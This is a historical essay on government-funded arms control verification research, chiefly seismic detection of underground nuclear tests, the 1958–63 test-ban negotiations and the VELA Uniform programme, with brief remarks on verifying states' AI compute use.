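# Government-funded verification research and the expert communities it built, from nuclear test detection to AI

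## What verification research is and why governments fund it before a treaty

Arms control verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Verification research is the scientific and engineering work on how to do that, such as recognising a distant underground explosion or confirming that a sealed container holds a real warhead without looking inside. Governments fund this work while a treaty is in force, but some have also funded it years or decades before a treaty existed, with no guarantee that there would be one. The United States began in 1959 with VELA Uniform, a Defense Department programme on detecting underground nuclear tests, and Finland began research on chemical weapons verification in 1973. Later efforts dealt with a monitoring system for a complete ban on nuclear tests and with the dismantling of warheads. Since about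 2020, researchers have also studied verification for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly how one state could check what another does with its computing power.

States want verification because each plans for the possibility that others will cheat. According to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technical questions, each country usually starts by assuming, "as a cautious working hypothesis", that the others would cheat if they felt sure of not being caught.

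### Detecting, identifying and living with doubt

Monitoring a nuclear test ban involves three steps. The first is detection, which means noticing that something happened. The second is identification, which means deciding what it was, for example an explosion rather than an earthquake. Both are technical tasks that improve with better instruments and more data. The third step, deciding whether the remaining doubt is acceptable, is political.

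According to the Office of Technology Assessment, seismic detection is limited mostly by background motion in the ground rather than by the instruments. Wind, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic constantly shake the earth slightly, and a seismic station has to pick out an event from that noise. Every network therefore has a threshold, the smallest event it can reliably detect or identify. The threshold for identification is always higher than the threshold for detection, because an analyst needs a clear signal to classify an event.

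Treaties on nuclear testing may set their limits by yield, the energy of an explosion, in kilotons of TNT equivalent (kt). Seismometers do not measure yield. They record ground motion, which seismologists convert into a magnitude, and each whole unit of magnitude means a tenfold change in the amplitude of the waves. To get from magnitude to yield, seismologists fit a formula to explosions of known size:

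m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that depend on the place. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a paper on the early test-ban talks, gives a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for the Nevada Test Site, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for part of the main Soviet site. The CTBT is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and is not in force. With constants like these, ten times the yield adds only about 0.8 to the magnitude, so the waves grow roughly sixfold. Because the rock differs, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kt in the wet volcanic tuff of Nevada but only about 2.5 kt at the Soviet site.

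All such estimates have some error, so a verifier can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm by accusing a state that has complied. In 1987 the Defense Department put the uncertainty of seismic yield estimates at a "factor of two", meaning a 95 percent chance that the true yield lies between half the estimate and double it. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if a state bound by a 150 kt limit conducted twenty tests at exactly 150 kt, a system with that uncertainty would have a 92 percent chance of giving at least one reading of 225 kt or more. A government that treated every reading above 150 kt as a breach would soon accuse a partner that had complied. The Office compared this with a speed trap. In a 55 mph zone, police do not ticket a driver whom the radar clocks at 58.7 mph, because speedometers and radar are both slightly inaccurate, but they do ticket one above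 65 mph. By the same reasoning, a government would need a reading of about 180 or 190 kt to conclude that a violation was likely.

The evidence can come from a distance or from close up. National technical means are instruments that a state owns and runs itself to monitor other states from a distance. Pierce Corden, writing for the American Physical Society, lists seismic sensors, ground stations, ships, aircraft and reconnaissance satellites. On-site inspection is a visit to the place where a party suspects a violation or has declared an activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) found that the United States and Russia relied on their own technical means for most of the information they needed, while treaties since the 1980s had added data exchanges and inspections to confirm it. Under the CTBT, Corden notes, a state can also cite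 evidence from its own sensors when it requests an inspection.

Inspectors may learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty. *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, reports that American negotiators counted such losses of information among the drawbacks of an inspection regime.

### Who decides that checking is good enough

The Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study describes an imaginary treaty that keeps each party on its own side of a river, which then freezes. The ice represents the chance of getting caught, and the depth of the water represents the consequences. Engineers can measure the ice and work out what weight it will bear. How thin it must be to deter the other side from crossing depends on how deep the water is and how badly they want what is on the far bank. The office observed that the people who can measure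 the ice are generally not the people officially responsible for weighing the risk.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has deemed a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Seismologists can estimate the probability that a network would record a 1 kt explosion, but seismology can't determine whether an explosion of that size is militarily significant. Technical authors have tended to accept this division. For example, *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper in *Science* from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, leaves the acceptable level of risk to "political and military judgments".

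The accuracy that officials consider good enough can also change when the physics has not. In 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty with its 150 kt limit, American officials considered a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates adequate. That factor was stated at 90 percent confidence, a looser standard than the 95 percent used later. By 1988 the acceptable factor had become 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people believed officials had chosen 1.3 only because CORRTEX, an on-site measuring method they had newly proposed, could achieve it.

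Statistics can make a political position look technical. In early 1987 a Defense Department official told Senate committees that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kt "may have, with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". A senator could easily conclude that the Soviet Union could test at twice the 150 kt limit unnoticed. The Office instead calculated how often a 300 kt explosion would be estimated at 150 kt or below, and found that this would happen less than once in 40 tries. Three such explosions would all be estimated that low about once in 64,000 tries. A country trying to cheat would also risk errors in the other direction, since a 300 kt test might be estimated at 450 kt.

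Even setting the alarm's sensitivity requires a guess about the other party. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, modelled a state that does not know whether its partner will violate the treaty in any case, comply in any case, or comply only under threat of exposure. A sensitive alarm changes the behaviour only of a partner that fears exposure, and with one that would comply anyway it produces only false alarms. The right sensitivity therefore depends on how likely each type of partner is, which cannot be measured in a laboratory.

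Whether verification is acceptable is a political question, but research can reduce disagreement about the facts. By 1988 nearly all experts agreed that seismologists could monitor tests above 10 kt well, even if a country tried hard to hide them. The remaining dispute was about smaller explosions and networks that had not been built. The Office of Technology Assessment expected many of those disagreements to end once a network had run for some time on Soviet territory and researchers knew how seismic waves travelled through the rock there and how noisy the sites were. Political disagreements would remain, but fewer people could present a preference about nuclear weapons as a technical doubt about monitoring.

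### Paying before there is a treaty

The usual argument for early funding is that verification methods take time to develop. The Office of Technology Assessment made this argument in 1991, using the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles (the INF Treaty) as an example. Soviet governments had refused intrusive inspections for decades, so American agencies had sponsored relatively little outside research on how to conduct them before the Soviet Union accepted them. Sandia National Laboratories began studying a system for monitoring the perimeter and gates of a missile site in late 1983. It took up a particular design only in late 1986, and then had three months to build a full-scale demonstration. The treaty also called for a radiation detector that could help distinguish a banned missile with three warheads from a permitted one with a single warhead. American engineers finished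 developing the detector after the two governments had signed the treaty.

The laboratories apparently coped well with the late start. The Office credited earlier, modest spending on longer-term research and an existing base of technology. It concluded cautiously that policymakers "might have benefited" from earlier research.

Governments also have other reasons to fund verification research early. A new technique can lead negotiators to consider a limit they would otherwise have dismissed as uncheckable. Treaties with many members also include states that have no spy satellites and still want assurance. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, contrasts politics, where détente can become confrontation almost overnight, with technique, where a problem once solved "is never unsolved". A government can therefore accumulate technical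 answers during the years when diplomacy is impossible. This is truer of published results than of skill, since a method is of little use at a negotiation if the people who understood it have retired.

Governments also fund this research to learn about foreign weapons, and an agency that funds a detector for that purpose may care little whether diplomats ever use it. The United States monitored Soviet weapons development whether or not an agreement required it. Richards and Zavales attribute the American and Soviet research efforts of about 1960 partly to the failure of seismology to support a test ban and partly to a need for information on foreign tests.

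Early research can go wrong, though. An official who took part in designing the INF inspections complained to the Office of Technology Assessment that some laboratory studies "have been built in a vacuum" and put forward ideas that policymakers had long known to be non-starters. Researchers complained of sudden requests to solve poorly specified problems. In 1990 the Department of Energy spent about $130 million on cooperative verification technology, including roughly $75 million on monitoring nuclear tests, and the Defense Nuclear Agency spent about $35 million more. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress had charged with coordinating such research, had less than half a million dollars a year for outside studies. Most government research money went to devices. Researchers working on a proposal to tag mobile missiles concentrated on the tag (a paint with reflective particles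 in it) and the machine to read it, and much less on how inspectors would use tags to catch an illegal missile.

### Technical communities and epistemic communities

Answering a negotiator's questions takes a technical community as well as devices. Such a community consists of the people, instruments, shared data, institutions and standards that let a field give answers negotiators trust. Trust is hard to observe, but the conditions that support it are easier to observe. Universities and laboratories train people in the subject, and jobs are available afterwards. Stations in different countries use common instruments, so their readings are comparable. Researchers can access one another's data, meet regularly, publish where rivals can find the mistakes, and get a hearing from negotiators.

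The 1988 study is itself evidence of an established expert community, because its advisory panel could not have been assembled without one. The panel's nineteen members included earth scientists from Columbia, Princeton and Berkeley, staff of the Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, a former Exxon scientist and a former Director of Central Intelligence. The study held separate workshops on network capabilities, identification, evasion and yield, and several of the same people took part in all four.

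Political scientists have a related but narrower idea, the "epistemic community". Peter Haas (1992), in the introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things: principled beliefs about what is worth doing, beliefs about what causes what, tests for what counts as valid knowledge, and a common policy enterprise. When leaders are uncertain what an action will lead to, they turn to people who can interpret the physical or social process in question, and those people may shape what a state sees as its own interest. Haas noted, however, that how far states act on experts' preferences still depends strongly on the international distribution of power,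 and that in one of the issue's studies, on post-war economic planning, experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict.

In the same issue, Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the idea to nuclear arms control. Leaders had no past nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations about one depended on theories and models developed by an American community of experts. Adler argued that this community played a key role in creating the international understanding and practice of arms control. He described it as a collection of factions that shared common ground against outside rivals. Later scholarship did not build much on this work. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research had been limited to groups of scientists and to single cases, which makes it hard to know whether experts mattered or merely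 happened to be present.

A seismologist who spends a career improving test detection but thinks a test ban unwise belongs to the technical community. That seismologist is not part of an epistemic community as Haas defines it, because its members must share a policy enterprise. Such people may be valuable to a treaty, since a sceptical senator has more reason to believe them.

### From money to treaties

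The ambitious case for funding verification research early is that public money builds a technical community, the community makes verification credible, and credible verification makes treaties possible. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

Funding may fail to build an expert community if it goes to hardware and quick studies, as much of the American spending of 1990 did. Even an established community may fail to make verification credible, because credibility depends partly on the audience. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) described American officials who wanted systems that gave unambiguous evidence, and used a simple model to argue that a more ambiguous system may be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. If he is right, making a system better at both could make it look worse at a ratification hearing.

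The link from credible checking to treaties is the most contested. *The politics of verification*, an article that shares its title with the SIPRI chapter, argues that the main obstacle to further limits on nuclear testing was the unwillingness of several US administrations to face the question of whether to go on testing at all, and never the feasibility of adequate checking. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification, and its results point the same way. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but the exceptions were large. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, while START I, a US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, scored 58.69. Political conditions at the time of negotiation explained the exceptions better than the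 danger of the weapons did. The scores come from a two-day research sprint and depend on weights that the team chose. The sample also includes only agreements that exist, so it leaves out any treaty that negotiators abandoned because they saw no way to check it.

Causation may also run the other way, from treaties to verification. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a treaty usually improves monitoring because it contains provisions to help the monitors. Finding good verification alongside a treaty therefore proves little about which came first. Programmes that governments funded before negotiations began are better evidence, though imperfect, since a government may choose to fund research on treaties it already expects to sign.

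An essay in War on the Rocks argues that with AI, the familiar problems of verification make one another worse. Each extra measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, attempts to limit that exposure leave doubt, and domestic opponents can use the doubt to demand still more assurance. Wan and colleagues expect that deep access to AI systems and their training data will be hard to obtain and justify, and that reporting duties and checks set off by agreed triggers are more likely.

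## The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 and the science that was missing

In the mid-1950s the nuclear powers tested weapons in the open air, and wind spread the fallout. In 1954 debris from BRAVO, a 15-megaton American test in the Pacific, fell on a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Opposition to testing grew, and by 1957 American, Soviet and British diplomats were discussing a ban. An explosion in the air is fairly easy to detect from far away by its pressure waves, radio signals and radioactive debris, so a ban on such tests alone would have needed little from seismologists.

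On 19 September 1957 the United States exploded RAINIER, a 1.7 kt device, so deep under the Nevada Test Site that all the radioactive products stayed in the ground. The weapons laboratories had practical reasons for testing underground. The head of Livermore's test programme recalled waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. But underground tests were also harder to detect. In *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, the physicists Harold Brown and Hans Bethe warned the US government in 1958 that a contained explosion releases no radio signal and no debris, leaving only seismic waves to detect it. Governments that wanted to ban all testing now depended on seismology, which was then a small field. According to Richards and Zavales, only a few tens of institutions in the world practised it, and outsiders rarely saw their paper records.

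### One explosion's worth of data

Early in 1958 President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked a panel under Bethe to study whether the United States could monitor a test ban. Its members came from the President's Science Advisory Committee, the Defense Department, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. In its report to the National Security Council, the panel asked for about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, mobile inspection teams and some overflight rights. It expected the two countries to have about 2,500 earth disturbances a year above a size that censors have blacked out in the public version. It estimated that analysts with about 45 well-placed seismic stations could identify 88 percent of these as earthquakes, leaving about 300 a year that might be explosions.

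Richards and Zavales describe a scheme of 24 stations in the Soviet Union and write that the panel thought a ban had small risks and large political advantages. But according to the panel's own report, its members could not agree on whether a ban would be a net military advantage. Edward Teller, the physicist who led the opposition to a ban, complained that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating. His complaint was unfair, since Brown and Bethe wrote their paper on concealment as an appendix to the report.

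Teller could more fairly have complained about the evidence, because RAINIER was the only contained nuclear explosion anyone had recorded. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that stations had detected it no farther than 250 miles (400 km) away. After scientists protested, the commission corrected the distance to 3,700 km, because a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion. The corrected figure suggested that distant stations could help detect small tests, whereas the first had suggested that only a dense network inside the Soviet Union could detect them.

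However, the second figure was too generous. Richards and Zavales looked at the Alaskan record and found many wiggles as large as RAINIER's within the same 24 hours. Around ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves of that size. An analyst who knew when the explosion had happened could pick out its signal, but a monitor without that knowledge would first have to work out which wiggles at which stations came from the same event, a step seismologists now call association.

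### The Conference of Experts

Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a treaty. Khrushchev at first refused, saying that a ban was a political matter. Eisenhower replied that technical studies were "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales think the Soviet government read this sentence to mean that the treaty was settled and the studies were a formality, while the Americans meant to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation therefore included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, whereas the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

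The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. For underground tests, the delegates had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, the direction of first motion. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards on all sides. The fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, carries this push through the Earth much as sound travels through air, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing on the rock in some directions and pulling on it in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. One clear downward movement therefore rules out an explosion, but upward movements at every station do not prove one, because all the stations that recorded the event might lie on sides where the rock was pushing.

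Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a restricted account that the CIA released in 1993, reports that the experts asked for a clear first motion at five stations or more. That rule largely determined the size of the network. By Western estimates, existing seismic stations could identify 5 percent of events equivalent to 1 kt or more, 50 percent at 5 kt and 90 percent at 20 kt. The head of the Soviet delegation, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, proposed adding 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the air, and leaving underground tests to the existing earthquake stations. The Western experts objected that switching a few wires at such a station could make an upward movement register as a downward one, and so make an explosion look like an earthquake.

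Two young American physicists, Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that identifying 90 percent of events of 1 kt or larger under the five-station rule would take about 650 stations around the world. Fedorov said the Soviet Union could not accept this. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, then relaxed the target to 5 kt. He proposed 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. This network would identify 90 percent of events at 5 kt but only a small percentage at 1 kt. The choice of threshold accounts for most of the gap between 650 and 170. According to Scoville, the Soviet experts would have settled for 130 posts at 5 kt, but they soon accepted the Western figure.

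Penney's system left about a tenth of events at 5 kt and above unidentified. The Soviet delegates estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and the Americans estimated 100. Inspectors would have to visit them, but the conference did not settle who would decide on inspections. The Western side wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to vote on each case, with every member able to veto.

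Scoville left the conference thinking that the Soviet Union did not plan to cheat. It had pressed for a system that could detect explosions as small as 1 kt, an odd request from a government planning secret tests. It had also accepted 15 to 20 foreign-supervised posts on its territory, sampling flights with foreign observers aboard and the principle of inspection. One conference is thin evidence of a government's intentions, but Scoville also predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught, and it did resume testing openly in 1961.

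### HARDTACK II and the arithmetic of small earthquakes

Treaty negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, and the three powers stopped testing soon afterwards. In the preceding weeks the United States had carried out HARDTACK II, a test series that included several underground explosions. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the new data undercut the experts' report. Explosions made weaker seismic waves than the experts had assumed, and American seismologists lowered RAINIER's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. They also found that a first motion had to be three times as large as the background noise, rather than twice, to be read reliably. Penney's network would therefore reach 90 percent identification at about 20 kt instead of 5 kt.

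A small change in magnitude matters because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. The relation is the Gutenberg-Richter law:

log N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes a year at or above magnitude M, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1, so N grows about tenfold for each unit that M falls. Richards and Zavales give a modern count of about 7,500 earthquakes a year worldwide at magnitude 4 or more. With b = 1, about 750 of these are magnitude 5 or more, and a network that covered everything down to magnitude 3 would have to sort out about 75,000. Even the 0.19-unit correction to RAINIER's magnitude means about one and a half times as many earthquakes of comparable size.

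The American estimates rose much further. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like 5 kt explosions, compared with the experts' estimate of 20 to 100. He placed 100 to 500 of these in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales judge that the true number for those two countries was about zero. Romney had estimated that there were 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year, nearly three times the modern count. He also thought that a network like Penney's could detect events only down to about magnitude 4 to 4.5, while modern seismologists would say 3 to 3.5. Finally, he underestimated how strong a signal an explosion of a given yield would make. All three errors made monitoring look harder, and their effects multiplied.

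Scientists from the two sides met again in Geneva in November and December 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, went through the transcripts and found that the two delegations had fitted different magnitude-yield formulas to the same few explosions. The Americans used M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviets M = 4.2 + 2/3 log Y. The formulas nearly agree for large explosions but differ by 0.55 of a magnitude unit at 1 kt, where log Y is zero. By the Gutenberg-Richter law, the American formula implies about 3.5 times as many earthquakes above the 1 kt level to distinguish from explosions. The delegations' own estimates differed by nearly that much. The Americans estimated 25,000 such earthquakes a year and the Soviets at first 7,400, which they lowered to 3,000 in their final report.

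The Soviet scientists had left out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 km from the explosions, where the structure of the upper mantle weakens seismic waves, so including those stations lowered the average magnitude. The Americans averaged the readings from all stations, and their statistician, John Tukey, accused the Soviets of distorting the numbers. The delegations also argued about whether the American seismograph met the specification agreed in 1958. *Seismograph diplomacy*, a study of these disputes, attributes much of the difficulty to the lack of standard instruments, which made readings from different stations hard to compare. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two most useful explosions had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

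Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was wise. He found no sign in the records that Washington had told its scientists to look for disagreement or that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The data were so sparse that either side's reading of them was possible. An American theory that a large cavity could muffle an explosion made the quarrel worse.

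### How many inspections

Because seismographs could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, the negotiators argued about on-site inspections. The Western governments first wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviet government wanted a political agreement to fix the number. In February 1960 the United States accepted a quota. It proposed to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75 and to inspect about 30 percent of the unidentified events above that level.

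| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 a year | No quota |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the earlier 12 to 20, number left open | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

Better seismology partly explains why the American position changed. By 1962 researchers funded by VELA Uniform had found that older estimates of shallow Soviet earthquakes, based on records from 1932 and 1936, were too high. They lowered the estimate for those above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, report that the estimate of unidentified Soviet events above that magnitude fell from between 60 and 100 a year to between 10 and 15. The 12 to 20 inspections the West had earlier demanded would thus have covered nearly all of them.

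Applied to 10 or 15 events, the 30 percent rule of 1960 gives three to five inspections, close to what Khrushchev later offered. But by the time he made that offer, the United States had dropped the magnitude threshold, partly because it was hard to determine, and was proposing to ban underground tests of every size, so smaller events counted too. The Americans estimated that between 50 and 75 Soviet events of all sizes would go unidentified each year. Their earlier estimate had been about two and a half times as high, but the new one was still several times the 10 to 15 events above the old threshold. Eight to ten inspections would have covered between a tenth and a fifth of the unidentified events, and no seismological calculation required that particular fraction.

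It was also unclear what an inspection would find. Inspectors would look for fresh mine shafts, excavations and supply traffic, and might then have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Swedish scientists thought the chance of getting one was poor, and according to Jacobson and Stein, American scientists increasingly agreed. Locating an explosion was hard too. In December 1961 the United States fired GNOME, a 3 kt explosion in New Mexico salt. Seismologists' estimate of its position was so far off that the explosion lay outside the 200 square kilometres that inspectors could have searched under a Soviet proposal. They also estimated its depth at about 130 km instead of the actual 350 metres or so, which would have led them to class it as an earthquake.

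Western governments valued inspections mainly as a deterrent to cheating, and they insisted on choosing the sites themselves, with help from their own intelligence. That demand worried the Soviet government, which regarded inspections as a cover for espionage. Jacobson and Stein mention the physicist P. M. S. Blackett's argument that the Soviet Union relied on keeping its missile locations secret because it had fewer missiles than the West. Many strategists disagreed with him.

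After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments tried harder to agree on a test ban. The Soviet Union offered to allow sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on its territory. The United States thought as few as seven stations might be enough, and the Soviet Union agreed to three. Early in 1963, after the talks had ended on 31 January, FAS, an association of American scientists, reported hints that Washington might accept fewer than eight inspections if the other safeguards were foolproof.

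### The treaty without underground tests

By the spring of 1963 it appeared that a comprehensive ban would not get the two-thirds majority it needed in the US Senate, even if the two governments agreed on how many inspections to allow, and Kennedy wanted more than the minimum. His government had already drafted a narrower treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans and required no international inspectors. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept such a ban. When the negotiators met in Moscow later that month, the Americans tried once more for a full ban and asked for meetings between their one seismologist, Frank Press, and Soviet colleagues. The Soviets said their seismologists were all away or otherwise unavailable. The foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August, the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect in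 October. The treaty contains no verification provisions, because each state could watch for tests in these three environments with its own instruments. It also stopped most of the fallout, which had done much to turn the public against testing.

Richards and Zavales write of the "perceived failure of seismology" to support a comprehensive ban, a perception they stress was wrong. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor at the level the United States had asked for in 1963, even without the Geneva network. If governments had built that network, it would have detected events down to about magnitude 3, lower than the magnitude 4 the Americans wanted. This judgment relies partly on hindsight, because the identification method that eventually worked came too late for the negotiators. The method they had, first motion, proved very unreliable because a P-wave often emerges gradually from the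 noise with no clear direction. In 1963 a seismologist could honestly doubt that anyone could police a ban on small underground tests.

Opponents of a ban still exploited the doubt. The Atomic Energy Commission, which published the 250-mile figure, wanted to keep testing. In May 1960 a study for the Defense Department estimated that 21 control posts in the Soviet Union would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion. Its planners had included large airfields and icebreakers, and officials declared it invalid within weeks. Soviet negotiators also resisted inconvenient data, refusing for most of 1959 to discuss HARDTACK II because the seismographs were not the model named in the 1958 report.

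Research brought the American and Soviet governments closer, as the Kennedy administration asked for fewer inspections when the number of unexplained events fell. It did less to persuade American opponents of a test ban. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, estimated that the proposed system could detect explosions down to about 1.5 to 3 kt in volcanic tuff. Nitze argued that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design below that level. Opponents can repeat this kind of objection however far seismologists lower the threshold. Jacobson and Stein concluded that the extent of control is "preeminently political and diplomatic, not technical".

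The Joint Chiefs of Staff set conditions for supporting even the limited treaty. The main one was an extensive programme of underground tests, which suggests that they would have resisted a comprehensive ban however well seismographs could detect such tests. Kennedy accepted this condition, and over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The Chiefs also asked the government to improve its ability to monitor the treaty and detect violations.

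## Project VELA Uniform: what the money bought, 1959 to 1970

When the Joint Chiefs asked for better monitoring in 1963, the Defense Department had been paying for research on it for almost four years. Its research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), had begun the VELA programme in 1959. VELA Uniform, the part that dealt with underground explosions, grew out of talks on a complete test ban, which had been running for ten months when it began. DARPA's *Vela* presents the programme as support for the 1963 treaty. That is a fair account of the VELA satellites, which watched for explosions in the atmosphere and in space, but not of VELA Uniform, because the treaty left underground explosions legal.

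### From the Berkner panel to ARPA Order 102

By early 1959 the HARDTACK II data and the theory of muffled explosions had cast doubt on the monitoring system agreed at Geneva. At the State Department's request, Killian appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement. Its chairman, Lloyd Berkner, was known for measuring the ionosphere, had worked on radar for the Navy, and had helped conceive the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of coordinated measurements. According to Hough (2008), in *Seismology and the International Geophysical Year*, Berkner had argued since a 1950 report to the State Department that science and national strategy could serve each other.

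In its report of 16 March 1959, the panel proposed raising the number of seismometers at each station from 10 to 100 to make first motion easier to read. An analyst shifts the instruments' traces in time until the P-wave lines up, then adds them. The wave grows in proportion to the number of instruments, N, but random noise grows only as the square root of N, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of √N. Going from 10 instruments to 100 therefore improves the ratio by a factor of about 3.2 at best, or half a unit of magnitude.

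Richards and Zavales list the panel's other proposals. The panel thought unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions could identify 98 percent of events equivalent to 1 kt. It suggested placing seismometers in deep boreholes, setting off a large series of chemical explosions and using computers to reconstruct waveforms. It also wanted modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing stations worldwide and generous support for basic seismology.

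On 2 September 1959 the Defense Department started a research programme in response to the report and made money available to ARPA. A few weeks later ARPA signed Order Number 102, which funded the Air Force to study test monitoring. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists the aims as a lower detection threshold, reliable identification criteria and techniques for on-site inspection, which also required better estimates of an event's location.

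### Seven figures for the money

Eisenhower announced a major expansion of the programme in May 1960 to support the Geneva talks. In *Vela Uniform*, Bates (1961) reported that the programme had cost $10 million in the fiscal year just ended and was now spending at a rate of about $66 million a year. He called it the largest project in terrestrial science in the United States at the time. Published spending figures differ because they cover different activities and periods.

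| Amount | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $0.5 million | Mid-1950s | All US government funding for seismology | Hough |
| About $0.7 million a year | Before 1960 | National support for pure seismology in the United States | Richards and Zavales |
| $18 million a year | Recommended in 1959 | Research, stations and instruments | Richards and Zavales |
| $12 million a year for two years | Recommended in 1959 | Chemical and nuclear explosions for monitoring research | Richards and Zavales |
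| $66 million a year | Spending rate announced in January 1961 | All of VELA Uniform, including prototype stations and explosions | Bates |
| $110.7 million | 1960 to 1963 | All of VELA Uniform, with 30 percent set aside for basic research | Hough |
| $202 million | Before 1970 | Total spending on seismology, including large arrays, without correction for inflation | National Research Council |

In *The politics of seismology* (*Social Studies of Science*, 2003), Barth puts the rise in annual federal support for seismology at more than thirtyfold. The other figures suggest a similar increase. Spread over ten years, $202 million is about $20 million a year, or 29 times the earlier $0.7 million. The four-year total of $110.7 million is nearly $28 million a year, or 40 times, but VELA Uniform also paid for explosions and work on inspection techniques.

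The $66 million annual rate probably did not last, because a full year at that pace, added to the first year's $10 million, would have used up more than two-thirds of the four-year total. The 30 percent for basic research mattered more to seismologists. It came to about $8 million a year, roughly twelve times what the whole field had been receiving. Richards and Zavales confirm that Congress provided the money the panel had recommended for seismology, but not for explosions.

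### Contractors, arrays and explosions

ARPA managed VELA Uniform with help from the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), the office that monitored foreign nuclear tests. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Departments of Commerce and the Interior, universities, companies and non-profit organisations also took part. ARPA also invited unsolicited proposals, including foreign ones. The Coast and Geodetic Survey, part of the Commerce Department, built the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN).

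Accounts differ on who decided what the universities would study. Hough writes that Norman Haskell, a leading seismologist, made most of the decisions on research proposals and could support the best science even when it didn't directly serve VELA's mission. Charles Archambeau, a student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) when the programme began, remembered Haskell as controlling little money. In an interview that Barth published as *Charles Archambeau* (1998), Archambeau gave more credit to William Best, an Air Force official who paid for university research and cared about educating young scientists. Carl Romney, whose 1959 estimates had made monitoring look hard, mainly funded industrial work on complete systems.

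Archambeau's account of the funding procedure suggests that universities had a great deal of freedom. The agencies published broad lists of subjects, such as the structure of the Earth or the physics of earthquake sources. Scientists chose the subjects that interested them and described their own plans to suit the list. Panels of other seismologists then ranked the proposals. Since the field was small, applicants usually knew who was on the panel and might avoid one full of rivals. Archambeau could not recall a panel rejecting a Caltech proposal outright. He also remembered a data-storage contract of about $2 million that he thought was a complete waste.

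By one account, most of the money went into equipment. ARPA decided to build seven small arrays in the United States to the specifications of the Conference of Experts. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, appeared able to detect magnitude 4 events, then taken as equivalent to 1 kt, more than 2,000 miles away, but analysts could not reliably identify events there below about 5 kt.

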